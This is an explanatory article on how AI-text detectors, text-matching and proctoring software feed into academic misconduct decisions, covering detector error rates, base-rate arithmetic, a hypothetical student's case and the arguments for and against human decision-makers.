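# Human judgment and automated scores in academic misconduct decisions: who decides, and who answers for the penalty

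## What happens between an automated flag and an academic penalty?

Academic misconduct is behaviour that gives a student an unfair advantage in assessment, such as copying without acknowledgement, buying an essay, consulting forbidden notes in an exam or, since chatbots like ChatGPT became common, handing in machine-written text where the course rules forbid it. Teachers and committees have always investigated such cases. Many universities and schools now also use software that scores a piece of work, or a student's behaviour in an exam, by how suspicious it looks. When the score passes a threshold, the software raises a flag. The flag is a reason to look into the case, and several more steps lie between it and a penalty. Institutions differ widely in how much the people responsible for those steps actually do.

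### The software that raises flags

Text-matching tools, the most familiar kind, compare a new submission with web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and report the share of overlapping text as a similarity score. The best-known product comes from Turnitin, an American company. This sort of copying has held steady through the arrival of chatbots. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) reports that consistently 6–7% of papers have a similarity score above 80%. FutureFive's *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use* reports that, of the papers above that line since April 2023, 91% mainly matched other students' work and 7.8% mainly matched internet sources. A high score can be innocent, since quotations, reference lists and assignment templates all produce overlap, but a teacher who doubts a match can find the source and compare the two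 passages.

An AI-text detector estimates whether an AI system wrote a text from the finished text alone, with no source to match it against. The teaching centre at the University of Kentucky describes two common methods. One compares the style of the text with the known habits of AI systems, and the other trains a model on large collections of human and machine writing until it can tell them apart. The meaning of the score depends on the product. In Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, the company's guide for instructors, the percentage is the share of the document's ordinary prose that the model classes as likely AI-generated. Other detectors give a probability for the text as a whole. A score of 80% may therefore mean that four-fifths of the prose was classed as likely AI-generated, or that there is an estimated 80% chance that AI wrote the text. Neither is the probability that the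 student broke a rule. The University of Kentucky adds that a score cannot distinguish a paragraph that a chatbot wrote from one that a student drafted and a chatbot tidied up. Some courses forbid both, and some forbid only the first.

A teacher can check a text match by comparing the two documents, but can't check a detector score in the same way. The score estimates how a single document was written, and nothing in the report settles whether the estimate is right. Turnitin's report highlights the suspect sentences but gives the teacher no source to compare them with. The University of Rochester's *Addressing AI Misuse* warns instructors that a second detector may well give a different estimate. Drafts or a conversation with the student can show how the essay was written, but someone has to gather that evidence separately.

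Remote proctoring software monitors students who sit exams at home, usually through the webcam, microphone and screen. It flags events such as a second face in the picture, a voice in the room or a long look away from the screen. Code-similarity tools compare programming assignments much as text-matching tools compare essays, and the better ones still find overlap after a student has renamed the variables and rewritten the comments. A reviewer can replay the flagged clip or read the two programs together, but may still be unsure of the explanation. A student may stare at the ceiling to think, and a short exercise may have only one sensible solution. With AI-text detectors, a reviewer may doubt whether the student used AI at all, and most of the current dispute is about these detectors.

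### How widely institutions use detectors

The University of Kentucky dates the first AI detector to January 2023. By that July, almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had enabled its detection feature, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023), though not all of them necessarily used it in decisions. Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* told staff in 2023 that the detector's percentage score could serve as an initial flag but should never be the only evidence behind an allegation. The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* reports that a growing number of American universities, including Yale and Cornell, have since banned or discouraged reliance on detectors as the main evidence of cheating.

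The clearest survey figures come from American schools. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) found in *Hand in Hand*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that 43% of public school teachers of sixth to twelfth grade used AI detectors regularly in the 2024–25 school year. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, gives the same figure from a 2025 national survey, in which another 27% had tried them. K-12 Dive reported that an earlier survey by the Center had put regular use at 39%.

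For universities the available numbers count submissions, which says little about how many institutions rely on the scores. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) covers the seven months from October 2025 to April 2026:

| Higher education in | Submissions through Turnitin's AI detector | Share scoring above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 million | 19.4% |
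| Australia | 3.1 million | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 million | 9.8% |

That comes to about 6.4 million submissions above 80% in the United States alone. If each had led to even a short conversation, instructors would have had to hold about 30,000 a day.

Several British universities are leaving Turnitin, but this is weak evidence that they distrust AI detectors. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Southampton and Newcastle objected to new licence terms on processing student work with AI. University College London gave the same reason in November for phasing out Turnitin's submission and marking tool, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Only Westminster mentioned the detectors themselves, which it called "probabilistic rather than conclusive". It also said that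 students found several submission systems confusing and that text matching did little against AI-written work.

### One essay, from score to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Ines, a second-year history student, submits a 2,000-word essay on the repeal of the Corn Laws for a course that forbids AI-written text. Her university runs it through Turnitin's AI detector, which returns a score of 64%.

Before anyone has judged her work, the software shows her instructor that number because it is above a threshold Turnitin chose. For results from 1% to 19%, Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a figure because its own tests found more false positives (innocent work that the software flags) in that range. From 20% upwards, the report gives the percentage and highlights the flagged sentences. A department may set its own, higher threshold for when it expects anyone to act.

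The instructor usually makes the referral that turns a suspicion into a formal case. Universities disagree about whether the instructor should talk to the student first. The University of Wisconsin–Superior, in its *Canvas* guide, suggests starting with a meeting with the student, who may have tracked changes to show or may have used writing software without knowing it had AI functions. The instructor then files an incident report if it still seems necessary. The University of Rochester wants instructors to contact the chair of its Board of Academic Honesty as soon as they suspect something, and to talk with the student after that. Schoolteachers often have no procedure to follow. Two-thirds of the teachers in the survey that K-12 Dive covered had received no guidance on how to respond when they suspect a student of forbidden AI use, and in DeJager's own, smaller survey of school staff, only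 about three in ten said their district had a formal AI policy.

Most of the work is in the investigation. At Rochester, the instructor notes what in the essay caused concern and meets the student quickly, because after a few weeks students often say they have forgotten how they worked. The instructor asks open questions, such as how the student found the sources or what they mean by a term. Elsewhere, an integrity officer or a panel may take over at this point. Ines's instructor has found that two journal articles in her bibliography do not exist. Ines brings a version history that shows nine days of writing, explains her argument well, and admits that a chatbot suggested the two articles and that she never looked them up.

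Someone must then make a finding, which is a formal conclusion about whether the student broke a rule. Instructors commonly settle minor or admitted cases, while a board or panel hears serious and contested ones. Rochester's instructors, with advice from the chair or a liaison officer, choose whether to send a warning letter, resolve the case themselves with a penalty, or have the board resolve it. They must document the case clearly enough for a board of non-experts to follow it.

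The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, called preponderance of the evidence in the United States, which requires that a breach be more likely than not. Some American institutions ask for "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard but still lower than the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ines's score of 64% can't be compared with the 50% threshold, because it is a share of her sentences and not the probability that she committed a breach. That probability depends on everything the decision-maker knows, including her version history, and on how often the detector is wrong. In her case, the finding can rest on the invented references and her own admission, without the score.

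School penalties in the survey by Laird and colleagues include lost credit for an assignment, detention, suspension and a failed class. University penalties range from a warning or a compulsory workshop, through a zero mark and probation, to suspension and expulsion. A penalty can also lead to harm that nobody decided on. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes the case of Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia whose paper was flagged for AI use in October 2023. Stevens had used Grammarly, a writing checker that the university recommended. She received a zero and academic probation, and the zero lowered her grade average enough that she lost a scholarship.

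An appeal normally goes to a person or body that took no part in the original decision. It is often narrower than students expect, limited to grounds such as a procedural error, new evidence or a disproportionate penalty, without a full rehearing. It also takes time. In Stevens's case, the misconduct and appeals process lasted six months.

### Four ways to divide the work between person and machine

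Processes with the same stages can divide the work very differently. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to Ines if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | What follows the 64% score | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalty | The system records a zero | The zero stands, and no one can stop it beforehand |
| Automatic outcome with objection | The system records a zero, which Ines may contest | The zero stands |
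| Approval | The system proposes a zero, and a person must confirm it | No penalty |
| Fresh decision | A person treats the flag as a lead and examines the case from the beginning | No penalty |

Universities' written policies tend to reject automatic penalties. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high AI score, like a high similarity score, does not prove misconduct, and that the detector is one of several ways to investigate a case. But if an instructor enters a zero on seeing the score and waits for the student to complain, the penalty is automatic despite the policy, and the student can only object afterwards.

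Approving an outcome and deciding afresh are harder to tell apart, because an institution can truthfully describe either as "a human decides". An approver starts with a proposed outcome and looks for a reason to reject it, while someone who decides afresh has to build the case and should be able to state it without the score, as Ines's instructor could. Approval becomes rubber-stamping when the person confirms the flag without examining the work. Full human review requires evidence, time and the authority to reject the flag.

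*AI Detection Tools in Higher Education*, a committee paper from February 2026, concludes that detectors add too little to justify adopting them or using their output as evidence of misconduct. On that view, a case would begin with a teacher's own suspicion, and there would be no automated flag to approve or follow up.

### What Turnitin tells its customers

In its help page *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?*, Turnitin states that it supplies data but does not determine misconduct, and that the final decision rests with the reviewer or instructor. It presents the score mainly as an occasion to discuss how the student writes. In its guide, Turnitin also warns that the model may misidentify human writing and that its output "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

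The warning is sound advice, and it also suits the seller because it leaves the customer to answer for any mistake. The company is less careful in its July 2026 press release with the submission figures, where it treats scores above 80% as a measure of how much students "outsource" their writing. Errors that would be serious in a single case can have little effect on an average over millions of papers, but an instructor who has read that headline may well interpret an individual student's score the same way.

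The words "sole basis" rule out an automatic penalty, but they do not settle how much weight the score may carry alongside other evidence, or how strong that evidence must be. ACU's guidance lists as such evidence fabricated references and quotations, incorrect information, and material that is repetitive or slightly off topic. An invented source is hard to explain away, but plenty of students wrote repetitive essays long before chatbots existed, and a teacher who has already seen a high score may read too much into the repetition. One reason the University of Rochester does not recommend any detector is that a positive result may sway instructors to see signs of AI use that are not there.

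## What does a detector score establish?

Software that works only from an essay's text can't calculate the chance that the student cheated. That chance depends on the course rules and on how many students break them, neither of which is in the text. An instructor can easily mistake a score of "98% AI-generated" for a 98% chance that the student cheated.

The percentage from Pangram, a rival detector, is a share of the text, like Turnitin's score, but it includes AI-assisted as well as AI-generated writing. GPTZero, another commercial detector, reports its model's confidence in one label ("AI", "human" or "mixed") for the whole document.

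GPTZero's score looks more like a probability. GPTZero explains that, ideally, when a detector gives a group of documents a score of about 79%, it is correct for about 79% of them. But Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detection, that this calibration holds only for the mix of texts the vendor used. A detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts will tend to overstate the chance of AI in a class where few students use it.

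### What share of flags are right?

Leave the percentage aside and take only the flag. Its worth depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of all submissions that break the rule; the detection rate *d*, the share of rule-breaking work that the software flags; and the false positive rate *f*, the share of innocent work that it flags. Correct flags then make up *b* × *d* of all submissions, and false flags (1 − *b*) × *f*. Bayes' rule, the standard way to get from "how often does the software flag cheats?" to "how often is a flagged student a cheat?", divides the correct flags by all flags:

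chance that a flagged essay breaks the rule = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays and uses a tool that catches 80% of the rule-breaking ones and flags 1% of the rest.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays that break the rule | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 800 | 2,400 |
| False flags | 98 | 90 | 70 |
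| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 90% | 97% |

Every column has the same software and nearly the same number of false flags, but a different number of real cases. A university with a lot of cheating could truthfully say that 97% of its flags are correct while wrongly flagging 70 essays. Schnell shows a starker contrast with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and AI texts. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, only 16% of the flags are correct, and if it wrote half, 95% are.

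The same rule is easier to use as odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a breach by *d* ÷ *f*, which is 80 in this example. At a 10% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 80 to 9. If other evidence favors the student so strongly that the odds start at 1 to 999, the same flag raises them only to 80 to 999, or a probability of about 7%. A decision-maker therefore can't judge the strength of a case from the flag alone, however good the detector is.

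The chance that a flagged text is human depends on how common AI-written texts are, as well as on the detector's error rates. If one book in a thousand were AI-written, and a detector caught 95% of those with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about one flag in ten would fall on a human author. People mistake the false positive rate for this chance in good faith. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by the organiser of a romance-book community who writes as veryfineprint, takes Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a one in ten thousand chance of being human.

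The base rate is hard to determine because a university observes only how many essays the software flags. It can estimate the base rate from the flagged share: *b* equals the flagged share minus *f*, divided by *d* minus *f*. In the first column of the table, the software flags 2.58% of essays, which gives a base rate of 2%. This estimate is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the true false positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the same 258 flags would imply a base rate of 0.7%, and only 23% of them would be correct. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a much more elaborate version of this correction to estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They let the error rates vary with language, text length and type of site, which most universities could not do for their own essays.

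In some settings the base rate of AI use is plainly high. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy through GPTZero. The programme forbade AI. GPTZero classed 29% of the 2025 essays as AI-written with high confidence, against 0.1% to 0.3% of those from the three cycles before ChatGPT could have affected them. If the old error rate still holds, about 99% of the 2025 flags are right. That would make a flag strong evidence in this case, because the detector's threshold was cautious, the rule was strict and AI use was very common.

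### Forty honest essays

A student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree, each with a 1% risk of a false flag, has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^40).

The calculation assumes that false flags are independent across essays, but students carry their style from one essay to the next. Suppose that 2% of students write in a way that the software falsely flags half the time, and that it never flags anyone else. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but over 40 essays those students would collect about 20 false flags each, while the other 98% would get none. If an integrity office treated a third flag as confirmation of the first two, it would be most confident about the students it had falsely flagged most often.

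The admissions essays offer a small check on how far real errors cluster by writer, since each applicant wrote about five. Under the loosest setting Isley and colleagues tried, which counts Pangram's "mixed" label as a flag, the software flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays and at least one essay from 11.9% of the applicants. If errors were independent and each applicant wrote five essays, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one flagged. The 2020 and 2021 figures were also lower than independence would predict, by about half a percentage point. So errors clustered by writer only slightly, if at all. This is a weak test, though, because it uses only about five essays per person, all in one genre and written for a selective programme. A handful of persistently misread writers would barely change these totals, and the average is little reassurance to an individual student whether or not errors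 cluster.

### Why published error rates run from 0% to 100%

The best recent results for detectors come from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 (news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews) and generated matching passages with four AI models. They then tested three commercial detectors on both sets, along with RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of the 2019 language model GPT-2. The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test using detector versions from June 2026 and 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists.

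Two other evaluations from 2026 come with much gloomier conclusions. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of academic papers, 306 of them from 2013–15 and the rest from 2023–25. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 pairs of documents from an English editing service, each pair consisting of a manuscript by a non-native writer and the version that a human editor had corrected. They ran these through 13 publicly available research detectors, none of them commercial. The clearest comparison uses only texts that predate ChatGPT, where every flag is almost certainly a mistake:

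| Evaluation | Human texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | Pangram 0–0.1%, Originality.ai 0.1–0.3%, GPTZero 0.7%, RoBERTa 90–98%, depending on the threshold |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established authors | Pangram and GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | GPTZero 0.1–0.3%, Pangram 0–0.1%, counting only the "AI" label |
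| Karr and colleagues | 306 academic abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram and GPTZero 0% |
| Park and colleagues | 104,752 unedited manuscripts, 2018–22 | 13 research detectors, from 0% to 100% |

The pessimistic study of commercial detectors agrees with the optimistic ones on unedited human writing. The last row is the outlier, and most of its spread comes from the choice of threshold. Whoever sets a detector's threshold can choose its false positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) explicitly chooses a rate of 1%, by scoring a large set of human-written abstracts and setting the threshold at their 99th percentile. Park and colleagues converted all 13 detectors' outputs to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for every one, which makes little sense for some tools. In *Who Writes What* (2025), GLTR,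 one of the 13, flags 99.3% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

Even at a threshold of 0.5, four of the 13 detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the manuscripts, nearly all by non-native writers. A university that ran essays through a free research tool at its default setting could do serious harm, but the 100% figure is weak evidence about a commercial product with a cautious threshold. Park and colleagues trust the relative shifts more than the absolute rates. The same human corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's flag rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Neither change has anything to do with AI, so these tools are partly detecting polish.

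The favourable rows also have gaps. None of the five evaluations includes Turnitin, the detector that most of the universities in this account use, and whose maker puts its false positive rate at less than 1% per document. The University of Melbourne has told its staff, with some justification, that much of the debate about error rates has been unrelated to Turnitin's tool. For the same reason, neither the bad results for GLTR nor the good results for Pangram can be applied to Turnitin. Even when a test finds no errors in *n* independent texts, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% for the 306 abstracts and 0.15% for the 1,992 passages.

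Old texts are the only ones that researchers can be sure are human, and people who read chatbot prose every day may have begun to write like it. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero 8.9%. These are not confirmed errors, since the researchers could not know which authors had used AI. The rates differed sharply by field, with Pangram flagging 26.6% of theology abstracts and 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues interpret this as uneven behaviour by the detectors. But if theological prose itself triggered the detectors, they should also have flagged theology abstracts from 2013–15, and neither flagged any. More AI use among recent authors is a likelier explanation, though a change in how people write could contribute.

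The detection rate, *d* in the formula, also varies, and the lower it is, the larger the share of flagged students who are innocent. In the tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram missed 1% to 3% of plain AI text at a cut-off of 0.5. When Epoch AI showed the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the pieces overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Results conflict for "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text to escape detection. Pangram largely withstood the one that Jabarian and Imas tried in 2025, but over 96% of AI rewrites got past both Pangram and GPTZero after Karr and colleagues ran them through a different one. If nearly all cheats used a humaniser and the detection rate fell to 4%, then at a 10% base rate and a 1% false positive rate, the software would flag 40 cheats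 and 90 honest students out of 10,000.

A study that could settle the matter would collect several essays, written under supervision, from each of a large and varied group of students. It would set the thresholds in advance, include Turnitin among the detectors, and test the essays again after the students had polished them with whatever tools their course allows.

### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

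Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot solve the problem, because students write so differently from one another that some of them will always write like the machine. The argument rests on the total variation distance between two sources of text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A distance of 1 means the sources never produce the same text, and 0 means they are indistinguishable.

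A detector's false positive rate for a particular student is at least its detection rate for AI text minus the distance between AI text and that student's honest writing. This is because the distance limits how much the probability of any event, including a flag, can differ between the two. Garland's illustration supposes that 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 from AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then flag those students' honest work at least 75% of the time. Averaged over all students, the false positive rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false flags among 10,000 students. If a university guarantees every student a false positive rate below 1%, and the nearest student is at a distance of 0.05, no detector that keeps the guarantee can catch more than 6% of AI text.

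The mathematics is sound and elementary, as Garland says, but the argument depends on whether 10% of students, or any appreciable number, write that much like AI. Garland says that nobody has measured this and that the numbers are illustrative, but calls them plausible, partly because detectors in 2023 misjudged so many non-native writers. Those mistakes are weak evidence that human and AI writing overlap, because a crude detector can confuse two kinds of text that a better one tells apart easily.

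The inequality can also be used in reverse, to limit how many students write like the AI. If a detector catches 80% of AI text and falsely flags only 0.1% of honest essays, then at most about one student in 750 can write within 0.05 of the AI text in question. The low error rates on admissions essays are therefore hard to reconcile with an overlap of 10%. They are still compatible with a few such students at every large university. The second result applies to those students, since an average false-positive rate of 0.1% doesn't guarantee a low rate for every student.

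A student can also deliberately shrink the distance between AI and human text by asking a chatbot to imitate the student's own earlier essays. Schnell shows that when human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector has an average error of half of one minus the distance. By setting the threshold, the user can choose whether that error falls on honest students or lets cheats through. In Epoch AI's imitation test, which used the vendors' default settings, the detectors erred by missing AI text.

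### Are some groups of writers at greater risk?

The belief that detectors discriminate against non-native speakers goes back to a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, according to Schnell. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the work, reports that the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The cause seems to have been perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Early detectors took low perplexity as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use common words, which are easier to predict. Having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary made the TOEFL essays look more human to the detectors, and the false positive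 rate fell to 11.6%.

All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, one would expect no more than about three. In 2023, an instructor who checked a suspicious result with a second detector would often have gotten the same wrong answer again. Some of that risk remains because related products share faults. Visokay and colleagues declined to count the commercial and open versions of Pangram as separate readings because their errors were too closely correlated.

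The 61.3% figure is out of date for current commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues looked for a higher false positive rate among international applicants and among applicants who had taken an English test, and found no evidence of one. Even closer to the time of the 61.3% finding, a team that built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, reported no disadvantage for non-native writers. International applicants use AI more (GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of them in 2025, against 39% of domestic applicants), so a university that relies on flags will accuse a larger share of them even if the software is equally accurate for both groups.

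The evidence on autistic writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums. The detector they used flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of posts from the general ones. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, the researchers could only guess who was autistic, and the detector was released in 2019 for GPT-2. The study is therefore only a reason to test current products on autistic writers.

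### Resemblance, origin and rule-breaking

A detector score is direct evidence only that a text resembles AI output. An accusation also requires that AI produced the text and that the student broke a rule by using it. Error rates measure only how often a detector is wrong about whether AI produced the text, and the better commercial detectors are now quite reliable on unedited prose. Isley and colleagues found that they performed much better than admissions officers reading the same kind of essay.

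However accurate a detector is, detecting AI use doesn't establish a breach, because many courses allow students to have a chatbot correct the grammar or smooth the style of a draft. Detectors respond to such edits. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero 65% after a small language model made extremely minor edits. Karr and colleagues had a newer model improve the prose of abstracts without seeing the papers. Before the edits, neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts. Afterward, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. However, the prompt asked for rewriting, which went further than some courses would permit.

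The "mixed" label does not reliably identify the permitted cases. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examined the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. Where the rules allowed polishing, all the detectors flagged too many compliant reviews, even when "mixed" counted as human. Where the rules banned AI entirely, Pangram would have classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, and GPTZero 10.5%. On the academic abstracts, Pangram had been the stricter of the two. Jabarian and Imas concede that encouraged uses such as grammar correction may be difficult to separate from others, and suggest a very low cap on false positives in education so that light assistance mostly goes unflagged.

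Where a course permits polishing, polished essays are innocent work, so flags on them count toward *f*, the false positive rate in Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays with a 10% base rate, 9,000 students are honest. If a fifth of them had a chatbot tidy their prose, as the rules allow, and the software flags 40% of those essays and 1% of the other honest essays, it produces 792 false flags beside the 800 correct ones. About half the flagged students have done nothing wrong, although AI did touch almost all of the flagged essays.

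A student can also break the rules and get a low score, as will probably happen with an essay bought from a human ghostwriter. Ines's score of 64% had nothing to do with her invented references and would hardly have changed if both articles had been real.

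## Why should a person decide, and what speaks against it?

Isley and colleagues found that commercial detectors recognise AI-written essays better than admissions officers do, so the reason for having a person decide can't be that people are better at spotting them. Defenders of human decisions give several other reasons, only some of which depend on the software making mistakes. One way to separate these reasons is to imagine a near-perfect detector of AI-written sentences and ask what a person would still be needed for.

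### Catching the software's mistakes

The most familiar reason for having a person decide is that they can catch errors. This assumes that the reviewer can tell wrong flags from right ones and removes more mistakes than they add. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of why rules call for human involvement, describes a Michigan system that accused people of welfare fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. An audit found that 93% of the system's accusations were wrong when it acted alone, and 44% when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review, and a 44% error rate is still indefensible.

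A fraud investigator can look up someone's earnings, but an instructor who only rereads a flagged essay has the same text as the software. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that people who try to spot AI writing have much the same problems as the machines. In the earlier example with a 10% base rate, the software produced 800 correct flags and 90 false ones. A reviewer with no further information who dismissed a fifth of them at random would leave 640 correct and 72 false, so about a tenth of the remaining accusations would still be wrong. If the reviewer talked to the students, and the new information led to dismissing two-thirds of the false flags and a tenth of the correct ones, 720 correct and 30 false flags would remain, and only 4% of the accusations would be wrong.

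This argument has almost no force if the detector is near-perfect. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one honest essay in 100,000. It would then produce an average of 0.09 false flags among 9,000 honest essays, while a reviewer who mistakenly cleared 1% of the 800 rule-breakers would let off eight. A university might still accept that trade, since punishing an innocent student is worse than missing a cheat, but the review would spare very few innocent students.

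### Facts outside the essay

A finding also depends on facts that can't be learned from reading the work. The instructor may have allowed grammar tools during a seminar, the disability office may have approved rewriting software, or a tutor may have suggested the phrase that looks out of place. In an example from *AI Detection and Accountability*, a 2026 teaching guide from Idaho, a statistics student hands in correct answers reached by a method that the class hasn't covered. The instructor asks the student to talk through one problem, and may learn that the method came from a tutor or earlier study.

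This argument would hold even if detectors were near-perfect, because they would establish only who wrote the words. A person may not be the only source of the missing facts, since a university could connect its software to the register of disability adjustments and to a list of what each course permits. But the software would be less reliable where permission was never written down or a rule's meaning is unsettled. In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, a paper against the use of detectors in education, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) observe that policies often forbid unauthorised AI use "in assessment" without defining when an assessment begins. Someone has to decide what such a rule means before anyone can tell whether a student broke it by brainstorming with a chatbot on the day the task was set.

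### A hearing before someone who can change their mind

An accused student is entitled to give their side, and a hearing is pointless if nothing they say could change the outcome. Listening to the student improves accuracy, because they often know facts that nobody else does, and it also shows respect. Crootof and colleagues describe the view that a significant decision by software reduces a person to their data, and note that some Europeans regard human involvement as a fundamental right. They also connect legitimacy with the chance to tell one's own story, which requires knowing the other side's story. It is much easier for Ines to answer the claim that she cited two articles that don't exist than to argue with a percentage.

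This argument would still hold if detectors were nearly perfect, at least for questions of permission and intent. But it doesn't obviously require a human listener. A current language model can read a student's statement, ask follow-up questions and revise its conclusion, while some panel members fail to do all of this when they are tired.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, however well a machine could hear a case. Jurors, for example, know that they could one day stand trial. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that democracy may need this reversibility only while the judges are human. If its purpose is to restrain people who might be careless with other people's lives, software with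 no interests of its own may not need it. Even if the original argument succeeds, it supports a panel with student members more than an instructor deciding alone, because lecturers don't hand in coursework.

Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. This only weakly supports having a person decide, because the source of the data mattered far more to the participants, and a person with no real power over the outcome might reassure them as much as one who actually decides.

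### Blame and a fitting penalty

Unlike a low mark, a misconduct penalty means that the student did wrong, so whoever imposes it has to consider intent and how serious the misconduct was. Ines was careless when she didn't look up the two articles. A student who bought a whole essay and lied about it would deserve a heavier penalty, even if the detector gave that essay a lower score. The share of a text written by AI is at best a rough guide to how badly the student behaved, and a near-perfect detector would only measure that share more precisely.

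A table of penalties could cover some of this, with separate rows for first and repeat offences or for minor and major assignments. Criminal courts use sentencing guidelines in a similar way, but Crootof and colleagues point out that judges sometimes depart from them because the guidelines omit some mitigating factors. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy cannot be automated and that there is a duty to keep some judgments human even if machines produce better results by every practical measure. In misconduct cases, however, a student who can describe a family crisis fluently is more likely to receive mercy than one who is ashamed to mention it.

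The argument from blame applies only to consequences that express blame. If an instructor can't tell whether an essay shows the student's own ability and asks for a supervised rewrite, nobody has to judge the student's conduct. Similarly, Bassett and colleagues say that a student who refuses to discuss their work as part of an assessment can fail it, but they treat this as a matter of grading, not integrity.

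### Someone to answer for the decision

Software can generate text that reads like reasons, but it can't lose its job or pay compensation, so someone else must answer for the outcome, however accurate the detector is. A university could do this without having a person decide every case, by letting software impose penalties and accepting liability for all of them, as a manufacturer does for its machines. The student would then have someone to complain to, but nobody who had considered the essay and could explain why it was a breach. The argument for a human decision in each case also has to assume that the university owes the student reasons from someone who weighed the case. That assumption is hard to deny for an expulsion, but less clear for a compulsory workshop.

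### The case for a fixed threshold

People judge inconsistently, often for bad reasons. In one study that Crootof and colleagues cite, juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. Academic misconduct decisions leave ample room for the same problem. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) refers to an analysis of 24 integrity policies, many of them so vague that individual instructors had substantial discretion. One student may get a friendly chat and another a formal charge, even if their essays and histories are the same.

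A fixed threshold removes that difference. The university can publish it in advance, test it on thousands of essays and measure whether it flags one group more often than another. Nobody can test an instructor that way. Software is also fast. Marley Stevens's case took six months, and a long investigation burdens even a student who is cleared.

Without software flags, instructors still choose whom to suspect, and may start with the student whose English has suddenly improved or who rarely speaks in class. Software that screens every submission at least applies the same test to every student.

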